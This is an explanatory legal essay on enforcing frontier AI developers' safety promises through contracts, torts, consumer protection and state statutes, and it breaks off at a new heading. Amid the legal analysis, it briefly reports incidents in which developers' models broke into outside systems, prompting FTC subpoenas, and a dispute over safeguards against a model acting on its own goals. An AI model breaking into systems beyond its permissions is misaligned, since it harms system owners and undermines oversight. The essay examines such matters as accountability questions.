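# Binding frontier AI developers through private contracts and civil courts

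## What does it mean to bind an AI developer by contract?

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. Companies use contracts to buy steel, hire staff and rent computers. Some writers on AI governance also want to use them to hold frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, to promises about safety. These companies train large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

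Private law matters here because public law imposes few requirements on AI developers in advance. California and New York have passed statutes that require safety frameworks and incident reports, but Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still calls the advance regulation of model development "anemic". Until that changes, he argues, tort law, the judge-made law of wrongful injury, will largely govern the field. Contract law, the other main branch of private law, lets the parties write the duties themselves.

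Suppose a developer promises not to release its next model until an outside testing firm has checked it for dangerous capabilities. The testing runs late, a competitor launches, and the developer releases the model anyway. Nobody has been harmed yet. Whether anyone can take the developer to court, and what a judge could do, depends heavily on how the developer made the promise and to whom.

### How a promise becomes a contract

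To find a contract, American courts look for an offer, an acceptance and consideration. *Formation of a Binding Contract* (2024), the instruction for Massachusetts juries, defines all three. An offer is a proposal clear enough that the other side can reasonably think agreeing to it will bind them both, and acceptance is that agreement. Consideration is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and the two contributions need not be equal in value. If a homeowner promises a neighbour $20 to mow her lawn and he mows it, there is consideration.

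Many public safety promises would be unenforceable as contracts because they lack consideration, something given in exchange for the promise. A company that announces on its website that it will wait for outside tests asks its readers for nothing and receives nothing from them. Massachusetts's highest court refused to enforce an oral promise to give money to a synagogue for the same reason. The congregation may have had good grounds to expect the money, but it had given nothing in return. A broad escape clause can have a similar effect. A developer that promises to test "unless we judge it unnecessary" has arguably committed to nothing, and a promise without a commitment cannot serve as consideration.

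The terms must also be definite. The parties have to agree on everything material, but they can leave some details for later. This helps with AI testing, because nobody can list every test a model will need months before it is finished. Massachusetts courts accept an agreement that depends on future events if it sets out formulas or procedures for narrowing the uncertainty. A promise of "adequate testing" would probably be too vague, but a promise to run "the tests in the firm's published protocol on the day training ends" gives a judge a standard to apply.

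Authorities differ slightly on whether a contract requires an intention to be bound. Massachusetts case law requires a present intention. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law excerpted in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*, does not, but under it a party can still prevent a contract by making clear that its promise has no legal effect. On either view, a developer that labels its safety policy "non-binding" makes the policy much less likely to be legally binding.

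A court can enforce a promise made without consideration (something given in exchange) if the promisor meant the other party to rely on it, and the other party reasonably did so and lost out as a result. This doctrine is called detrimental reliance or promissory estoppel. A standard example is a general contractor who prices a job using a subcontractor's bid. The claimant must still prove every other element of a contract, so a vague promise is unenforceable no matter how much someone relied on it.

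### What a court can do about a breach

Courts usually do not make people keep their contracts. A party has the power to breach, though not the right, according to the textbook chapter SAALCK's *Remedies*, and the ordinary consequence is an award of money. In California, home to several frontier developers, damages cover the loss that the breach caused or would ordinarily cause. The state's code, as reproduced in Justia's *2005 California Civil Code Sections 3300-3322* (2005), excludes damages whose nature and origin the claimant cannot clearly establish. In the case of the untested release, if the developer had hired the testing firm, the firm could claim its lost fee, but any loss it suffered because an unchecked model is on the market would be nearly impossible to prove. The wider public, which carries the risk, is not a party to the contract.

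Contract damages are also limited to losses the parties could foresee when they signed, and they never include punitive damages for a breach alone, however deliberate. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*, Corrigan (2024) explained that limiting damages encourages commerce by letting businesses estimate their exposure in advance. A developer racing a competitor can make the same estimate and may find that breaking its promise costs less than waiting.

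Instead of awarding money, a court can issue an injunction, which orders someone to do something or refrain from it. When the order is to perform a contract as promised, lawyers often call it specific performance, as the teaching text on Open Casebook explains. Courts grant specific performance only where money would not adequately compensate the claimant, according to OpenStax's *Breach of Contract and Remedies*. That condition looks fairly easy to meet here, for the same reason that damages are so hard to prove. English law is similar in that damages are available as of right, while specific performance is at the judge's discretion. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press adds that disobeying such an order is contempt of court.

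In California, whether a court can order a developer to keep its promise also depends heavily on the wording. Section 3390 of FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* says a court cannot order performance if the terms leave the precise act unclear, or if the promise was to procure the act or consent of a third person. A companion provision, in the older edition on Justia, bars injunctions against breaching a contract that a court would not specifically enforce, with an exception for some personal-service contracts. So a judge may be unable to enforce by order a promise to a customer to "obtain the testing firm's approval", because approval is the act of a third person. A promise "not to release the model before the firm delivers its report" seems safer, because it concerns the developer's own conduct. How a court would read either clause is a guess, but there is no downside to using the second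 wording.

The parties can also agree in advance on the damages for a breach, known as liquidated damages, which makes proof easier. A developer in California could not insist on paying that sum and releasing the model, because section 3389 of the code, also on FindLaw, allows specific performance of an otherwise suitable contract even when the party in breach is willing to pay.

Enforcing a contract in court works much better if the claimant reaches a judge before the developer releases the model. After release, a judge might still order the developer to take the model off its own servers. But if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), other people have copies, and an order to the developer can't recover them.

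### Torts, public agencies and arbitrators

A contract claim rests on a promise, while a tort claim rests on a duty that the law imposes regardless of any promise, above all the duty not to injure other people. Lumen Learning's *Tort Law Defined* explains that only the parties to a contract can sue under it, along with third-party beneficiaries, such as the person named in a life insurance policy. In tort, anyone to whom the defendant owed a legal duty can sue. In the nineteenth century, the rule of privity, which lets only a contract's parties enforce it, also stopped most people from suing in tort over a dangerous product unless they had a contract with the seller. Lawfare credits *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case, with removing that barrier.

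Tort damages are also broader. California allows compensation for all the harm that a wrong caused, foreseeable or not, and punitive damages on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. But a tort claim generally requires an injury. A broken contract is not in itself a tort, and under the economic loss rule a party whose only loss is financial normally has to sue on the contract. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It is still unsettled whether a model counts as a "product", which would bring it under stricter rules. Nobody has a negligence claim on the day of the untested release, because it has not yet injured anyone. If an intruder later uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient dies, the family may have a claim, and the skipped test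 would be an obvious piece of evidence.

In *Rattagan*, the two kinds of claim overlapped. Michael Rattagan, a lawyer in Buenos Aires, was the registered local representative of two Uber subsidiaries. He alleged that Uber hid its plan to launch in the city despite officials' warnings, that police raided his office after the launch, and that the authorities later charged him with aggravated tax evasion. The court held that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the claim can be established independently of the contract and the conduct exposed the party to a risk of harm beyond what both sides reasonably contemplated when they signed. If the developer deceived a testing firm about the release date, the firm could try the same argument, but a lost fee would hardly count as harm the parties hadn't contemplated.

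A public agency can act against a developer without having a contract or being injured itself, but it needs a law to enforce. California's Senate Bill 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Under that bill, the developer could have owed large damages for the untested release, regardless of what it had promised. But damages come only after the catastrophe, and few public rules let an official halt an AI system beforehand.

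The parties to a contract can also agree to have their disputes decided by an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose authority comes from their agreement, instead of a court. Agreeing to arbitrate can itself supply consideration. In *Miller v. Cotter*, a 2007 decision that the Massachusetts jury instruction cites, the court found a reciprocal exchange because the parties gained arbitration and gave up litigation. Arbitration can suit a dispute over an unreleased model because the parties can choose someone who understands the tests and require a decision within days. But an arbitrator has no general authority over anyone who didn't agree to the process, and if the developer ignores the decision, the testing firm has to go to court to enforce it.

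### Four places to put the promise

The developer in the example could make its promise publicly, in a negotiated contract, in its charter or a trust, or under the rules of a private certification body.

| Route | Who takes on a duty | To whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Usually nobody, as a matter of contract | The public at large | Exceptionally, someone who relied on it and lost out; an agency, if a statute covers it |
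| Negotiated contract | The signatories | Each other | The signatories and any third-party beneficiary |
| Charter or trust | Directors or trustees | The company and its shareholders, or the trust's beneficiaries or purpose | Typically shareholders or trustees; for a charity, a state attorney general |
| Private certification | A developer that joins the scheme | The certifying body | The certifying body |

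If a developer promised in a blog post to run tests, most readers have no legal claim when it doesn't. A hospital might have a reliance claim if it bought access because it expected the tests and then had to pay for a replacement. It would have to show that the developer intended buyers to rely on the post, and a careful company will have disclaimed that intention.

If the commitment is in a signed agreement with the testing firm, which promises staff and confidentiality in return, the same conduct is clearly a breach. The firm can sue for its loss and, if it learns of the plan in time, ask for an injunction. But it may prefer not to, since Ramakrishnan points out that independent evaluators depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to their systems and so have strong reasons to avoid upsetting them. If the firm doesn't act, a third party can enforce the clause only if the clause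 was meant to benefit that third party.

A charter binds the people who run the company. The dispute would be over whether the directors breached their duties when they approved the release, and a broad mission of developing AI safely leaves them a lot of discretion. They might have weighed the mission and decided, wrongly but lawfully, that the model was safe enough. A charter that specifically forbids untested releases would leave them less discretion. Even then, the testing firm and a worried user would normally lack standing, the legal right to bring the case.

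Under certification, the developer follows a private body's rules in exchange for its seal of approval. Once a model is released, the body can withdraw the seal, but the model stays on the market unless the rules also gave the body a right to block it. Losing the seal hurts the developer more if customers or insurers insist on it. Banking offers a precedent for enforcement by a private body. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house inspected any member bank that became the subject of rumours and published the results. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that failed the inspection. A United Nations scientific panel on AI lists a state-backed version among its options, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license.

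### The case for private routes, and the main objection

The strongest argument for contracts is probably that the parties can change them quickly. Senate Bill 1047 identified the models it covered chiefly by whether their training used more than 10^26 operations. The month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question, and a smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Two companies that had put the wrong threshold in a contract could correct it in a week.

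Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a shortage of technical knowledge in government and expect American states to write rules that differ from one another. A contract, by contrast, can draw on the evaluators who know the systems, and it can cover a company's releases in every country at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan still want a statute that applies to large developers as companies, whatever the properties of their models, and they do not conclude that private governance should take over.

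A contractual duty to test would also help with a weakness in tort law. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. A developer that has agreed with another party to run tests has less freedom to avoid learning about those risks.

However, a contract binds only those who sign it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, three of whom work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, add that a contract is least binding when it matters most. A developer facing a stop on years of work can withdraw, restructure, or move the work somewhere the contract does not apply. They still see contract as a useful step between voluntary publication and law, and want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make outside supervision a condition of doing business. They acknowledge that this will bind only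 willing developers.

Contracts are easy to amend, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Two companies that can update a testing clause in a week can waive it just as quickly to release a delayed model, and outsiders will often have no right to object.

Even a well-drafted contract with a determined testing firm would have restrained only one of the two companies. If the competitor, whose launch prompted the untested release, had promised nobody anything, its own untested release would breach no contract. Anyone who objects would have to wait for an injury and sue in tort, or hope that a legislature has given a public agency a rule to enforce.

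## Can anyone enforce the safety promises developers make in public?

Frontier developers have made most of their safety promises to the public at large. Governments brokered three joint statements, at the White House in July 2023, at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. Most developers have also published their own safety frameworks. Almost none of these promises are enforceable as contracts. But a consumer protection agency can sometimes treat a broken promise as deception, and since January 2026 a California statute has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

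### The promises as contracts

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the eight commitments set out in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Several are too vague for a judge to apply. For example, the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to "prioritize research" on societal risks, but nobody could identify when a company had broken either promise. Two commitments are firmer. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for every major public release in scope. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run.

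Even these two have an uncertain scope. They cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, they cover nearly every major model released since. If it moves with the frontier, a developer that only catches up with its rivals has no obligations under them. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

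The larger problem is consideration, since the government gave nothing in return. Courts accept forbearance as consideration if the parties bargained for it, but it is hard to find a bargain not to regulate in this document. The administration announced in it that it would keep pursuing executive action and legislation, and the companies said only that they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover the same issues. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable.

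The Seoul commitments contain a much stronger promise. Sixteen organisations agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) leaves each company to choose its own thresholds and assess whether its safeguards suffice. Another clause allows a company's approach to "evolve in the future" if the company explains the change publicly. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but, again, promised nothing in exchange. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The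 parliamentarians had no legal claim, and the dispute went no further.

Companies wrote many of their own frameworks to meet the Seoul commitments. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris summit of February 2025. A framework can name specific tests and thresholds, making it far more precise than a joint statement, but a company issues it alone and can usually amend it alone. American courts have been unreceptive to contract claims over similar documents. In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a suit by passengers who said Northwest Airlines had broken its website privacy policy by giving their data to NASA. The court held that the policy was a general statement that created no contract, and noted that the passengers did not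 claim to have read it.

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence probably comes closest of the four to being a contract. OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the same page, and one party's promise can be consideration for another's. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. The companies promise to run "robust internal controls", to have an internal team check them, to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Near the end they declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

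However, those involved have described the Accord as something other than a contract. President Trump called it "morally" binding when a reporter asked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of voluntary principles, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Those descriptions alone would probably prevent a contract. The duties are also limited. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the document establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so a company could hire a friendly auditor for a narrow review and claim to have complied. Even if a court did find a contract, the natural claimants would be the signatories, and it's difficult to see why Meta, for example, would sue Google for failing to set up a board committee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters that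 the pact was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately pledged that month to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access.

### Reliance on a public promise

A public promise might be enforced through promissory estoppel, which needs no consideration but does require reasonable reliance. Suppose a safety engineer turned down a better-paid job to join a developer because it had pledged not to train models it could not make safe. If the developer abandons the pledge, she can show that she relied on it, but a court would ask whether her reliance was reasonable when the company had called the pledge voluntary and reserved the right to revise it. The Seoul clause about evolving approaches gives developers an answer to almost any reliance claim, because it warns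 readers that the promise may change. If she won anyway, she would probably recover something for the salary she gave up, but a court is very unlikely to order the developer to stop training a model because one employee relied on its pledge.

The public has usually done nothing in reliance on the promise. The claim would fail sooner in England, where courts generally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence, for instance against a creditor who goes back on a promise not to collect a debt. Nobody could therefore use it to sue a developer over a broken pledge.

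### Broken promises as deception

Consumer protection law does not require a contract, and it suits promises to the public better. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way, meaning one likely to affect the consumer's choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive, or that any particular person relied on the statement and lost money.

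A few days after the first White House announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the FTC could enforce the commitments even though they were labelled voluntary. The main precedents it cites are cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring European personal data to the United States. False claims of compliance were illegal even though joining was voluntary. The FTC has brought similar cases over self-regulatory codes in advertising. It also judges the net impression that a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so careful hedging protects a company less than it would in a contract case.

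There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. First, most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye concedes, so judges have rarely tested the theory's limits. Second, the FTC must show that a false claim was material, meaning likely to affect a customer's decision. A parent choosing a chatbot cares whether it is safe for children, so a false claim about that is plainly material. It's less clear that an ordinary subscriber would have cancelled on learning that the company had skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, although the skipped test might matter far more to everyone else. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which would help its case if the company had advertised its testing.

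Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, because Congress gave it that job and federal courts have held since the 1970s that private persons cannot sue under the section. A first case typically ends in an order to stop the deceptive practice, and the company faces civil penalties if it breaks the order. Such an order would make a voluntary promise binding, but only if the agency chooses to act.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI and deception that has little to do with catastrophic risk. It targets companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards ideological goals instead of what the user asked for. In the agency's view, AI companies have implicitly told consumers that their systems give the most accurate output they can (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception, but deliberate, undisclosed distortion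 may, even if a state law required it. The comment period closed on 31 July.

The reasoning could still matter for safety promises. Steptoe, another law firm, reads the proposal as extending deception law from what companies claim about their products to how they design and train them. If marketing a model as a problem-solving tool implies a promise of accuracy, then marketing it as carefully tested might imply a promise about the tests. But the proposal also lets a company change what consumers expect through a prominent and persistent disclosure, for which a line in the terms of service isn't enough. It would be hard to accuse a developer of deceiving anyone about its tests if it had openly announced that it no longer runs them before release.

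The agency then turned to safety more directly. On 30 September, the day after the Accord, it confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the summer. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside systems. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover documents on those incidents and on safeguards, as well as marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies told customers with what they did, though it has accused neither company of a violation.

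State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer statutes and, unlike the FTC, have already gone to court. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. The sums at stake can be large. The suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

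The reported claims mostly concern what OpenAI told users about a consumer product, which has little to do with the Seoul thresholds. But according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, the states also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would restrict OpenAI more than anything in the Accord. It also looks like the hardest part of the case to win, because a court would have to connect misleading statements about a chatbot to an order about future research. Many state consumer statutes also let private buyers sue, usually if they can show that they lost money.

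Investors can sue under securities law over a material misstatement that a company made knowingly or recklessly, if they relied on it in buying or selling shares and lost money when the truth came out. Buyers in a public offering have an easier claim over false statements in the offering documents, because they don't have to prove that the company knew the statements were false. These claims will matter more as developers go public, but companies can prepare for them by disclosing risks. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, as Basu describes it, warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and an investor who received that warning can hardly claim to have thought the business was safe. Vague promises are also weak grounds for a claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over its chief executive's breach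 of a code of ethics that the company had publicised, because the code was aspirational. A false statement that a named test took place would support a much stronger claim.

### Checking whether a company kept its word

A deception case requires evidence that the company's conduct fell short of its statement. Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of that evidence is public. They turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

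A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might have excellent security that it sensibly keeps secret. High scores are probably a more serious problem for enforcement, because they show only that a company has disclosed a practice, and the practice may not work or the disclosure may be false. For example, a developer could report an external red-teaming exercise that lasted two days. A lawyer looking for a broken promise can use the scores to see which companies have told the public least, but only an investigator with power to demand documents can go much further. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form that outsiders can verify.

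### Statutes that give published frameworks legal force

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The statute mostly leaves the content to the developer. It doesn't require a particular threshold or a pause, but a developer that includes one in its framework must legally follow it. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

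Consideration and reliance no longer matter under such a statute, because the duty comes from the legislature. The public still can't enforce it. Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than one per cent of what a frontier system typically costs. Certain employees who report dangers can sue the company, but only for retaliating against them.

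New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach after amendments in 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates no private right of action, so private persons cannot sue under it.

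An early dispute under the California statute was about what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as posing a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined a high cyber risk with an ability to act autonomously over long periods. The Midas Project could complain to the attorney general but could not ask a judge which reading was right, and no enforcement case appears to have followed. A company that writes its own rules has an obvious reason to keep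 them vague, and a modest penalty for breaking clear rules probably strengthens that reason.

### Can a developer take a promise back?

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and formally removed the promise in 2025. Wildeford argues that companies can withdraw such commitments whenever they want and face few immediate repercussions. Anthropic is a harder test of that claim because its original promise was unusually clear. In 2023, under its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The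 new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing models was less conclusive than it had assumed when it set the old thresholds, and that no company could implement some of the strictest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

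Critics replied that a pause pledge is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise that lapses once rivals are close offers little protection in a race. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worried that without fixed thresholds danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. Anthropic's reasons seem to make a better case for binding every developer than for the value of its own promise.

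Very little in the law prevented Anthropic from changing its pledge. No one had given consideration for it, and anyone who had relied on it would have faced the same objections as the safety engineer. A deception claim would be difficult because Anthropic announced the change. Such a claim would have a better chance against a company that kept advertising a pledge it had already decided to abandon. The FTC has limited one kind of withdrawal. In 2004 it settled with Gateway Learning, an educational publisher that had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. A customer who paid for a year's service because of a pause pledge might try a similar argument, but a safety pledge has no obvious equivalent of the data that Gateway's customers had already handed over.

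Senate Bill 53 does not stop a developer from withdrawing a promise either. A developer that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to convince anyone that the justification is good. A developer can also leave its most demanding promises out of that framework. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the California law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

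An abandoned pledge could still count against a developer in a negligence case. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding what care was reasonable, and Wildeford notes that voluntary commitments can become industry practice. If one of Anthropic's later models injured someone, the claimant could offer the 2023 policy as evidence that the company once considered a pause feasible and prudent. Anthropic would answer that it had learned better since and that no competitor was pausing, and the second argument would get stronger each time another developer dropped a similar promise.

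## What do the developers' standard terms oblige them to do?

Everyone who subscribes to ChatGPT or Claude has a contract with a frontier developer. The subscriber pays a fee for a service, so the contract has the consideration that most public safety promises lack. But the developers' lawyers wrote these contracts, which contain very few safety obligations that customers can enforce.

### What the developers promise

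OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users, except those in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, who have a separate version. The terms oblige OpenAI to give 30 days' notice before it raises subscription prices or changes the terms in a way that materially hurts users, and to refund prepaid services if it discontinues them. OpenAI doesn't promise to test a model before release, to follow its own safety framework or to withdraw a model that proves dangerous. It supplies the service "as is" and disclaims all warranties (promises about quality) as far as the law allows. Users agree that they rely on the model's answers at their "sole risk".

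OpenAI's terms also contain a merger clause, which makes them the entire agreement with the user and cancels earlier promises. American courts generally enforce such clauses. A user who subscribed because of OpenAI's published safety framework would therefore struggle to argue that the framework was part of the contract. The terms do incorporate OpenAI's usage policies, but those are rules for the user.

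Business customers get somewhat more. In an older version of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation, including published documentation, in all material respects. It also promised to maintain a security programme with regular risk assessments. A customer might argue that a public report on a model's safety tests counts as documentation, and that a false claim in it therefore breaches the contract. That argument is weak, and OpenAI could defeat it by defining "documentation" more narrowly. A new services agreement replaced these terms in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

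Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its models. According to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, Anthropic promises not to train models on customers' content and may suspend access without liability over a security or compliance problem. OpenAI reserves a similar right to suspend individual users whose activity could harm anyone. The suspension clauses are useful for safety because they let a developer cut off a dangerous use without owing damages, but they don't require it to do so.

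Google's general terms of service, which apply to the Gemini app, were more generous in the version that took effect in May 2024. Google promised to provide its services with "reasonable skill and care", which is close to the negligence standard, and did not require arbitration.

The table compares the main terms. An asterisk marks an entry from OpenAI's older business terms. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, here usually from a third party's lawsuit.

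| | OpenAI, individuals | OpenAI, businesses | Anthropic, businesses | Google, individuals (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties accepted | Notice of adverse changes; refund if the service ends | Match the documentation; maintain a security programme* | Not train on customers' content | Reasonable skill and care |
| Most a customer can recover | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
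| Indemnities | None from individuals | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims over its inputs, apps and misuse* | Anthropic covers copyright claims; customer covers claims over its data and misuse | None from individuals |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with a 30-day opt-out; no class actions | Arbitration; no class actions* | Arbitration | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
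| Changes | 30 days' notice if materially adverse, otherwise on posting | Most price changes take effect 14 days after posting* | 30 days' notice of price changes | Reasonable notice of material changes |

ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives OpenAI's current liability cap for business customers, and its *Limitation of Liability Cap* gives Anthropic's. Anthropic's copyright indemnity dates from January 2024, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. For individual Claude users, ConductAtlas has one record of a cap at six months' payments and another at twelve, both with a $100 minimum.

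### What a liability cap does

Suppose a business pays a developer $60,000 a year for a model that runs its ordering system. The developer breaches the contract, the system fails and the business loses $40 million. If the cap is the fees paid in the previous twelve months, the business recovers at most $60,000. It may get less, because OpenAI and Anthropic generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, which probably make up most of the $40 million. If the business had paid for only one month, the cap would be $5,000.

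A cap also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the failure. If the failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, the customer's expected annual loss is $400,000, but the developer's expected liability is $600. A $10,000 safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying, but the contract gives the developer no financial reason to buy it. The developer might still do so to protect its reputation.

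There are good reasons for some cap. A $60,000 fee can't sensibly include insurance against a $40 million loss. The customer knows better than the developer how much depends on the model, and can keep a backup system or buy its own insurance. Caps are also common outside AI. ConductAtlas has found them at 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Each customer has its own cap, so a failure that hit 10,000 customers of this size could in principle cost the developer $600 million if they all claimed.

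OpenAI's older business terms lifted the cap on liability for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and wilful misconduct. A customer who could prove that OpenAI knew about a serious defect and ignored it might have recovered much more than a year's fees.

### Arbitration and class-action waivers

OpenAI's terms for individuals prohibit class actions, in which many people with similar claims sue together. A class action is often the only affordable way to pursue small losses. A user with a complaint must first try to settle it informally for up to 60 days and then go to a private arbitrator, unless she opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening her account. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50.

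Either side can still bring an individual case in a small-claims court, and either can ask a judge to stop misuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property. The second exception mostly helps OpenAI, which can go straight to court to stop an abusive user. It doesn't let a user do the same to stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

An OpenAI user can request "public injunctive relief", an order that protects the public, but a court will consider the request only after the arbitration has finished. OpenAI could not easily have removed this option, because California's Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a company cannot make consumers give up that remedy altogether. If a user wanted such an order to stop OpenAI from releasing an untested model, OpenAI would probably release it long before the court hearing.

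### How common these terms are

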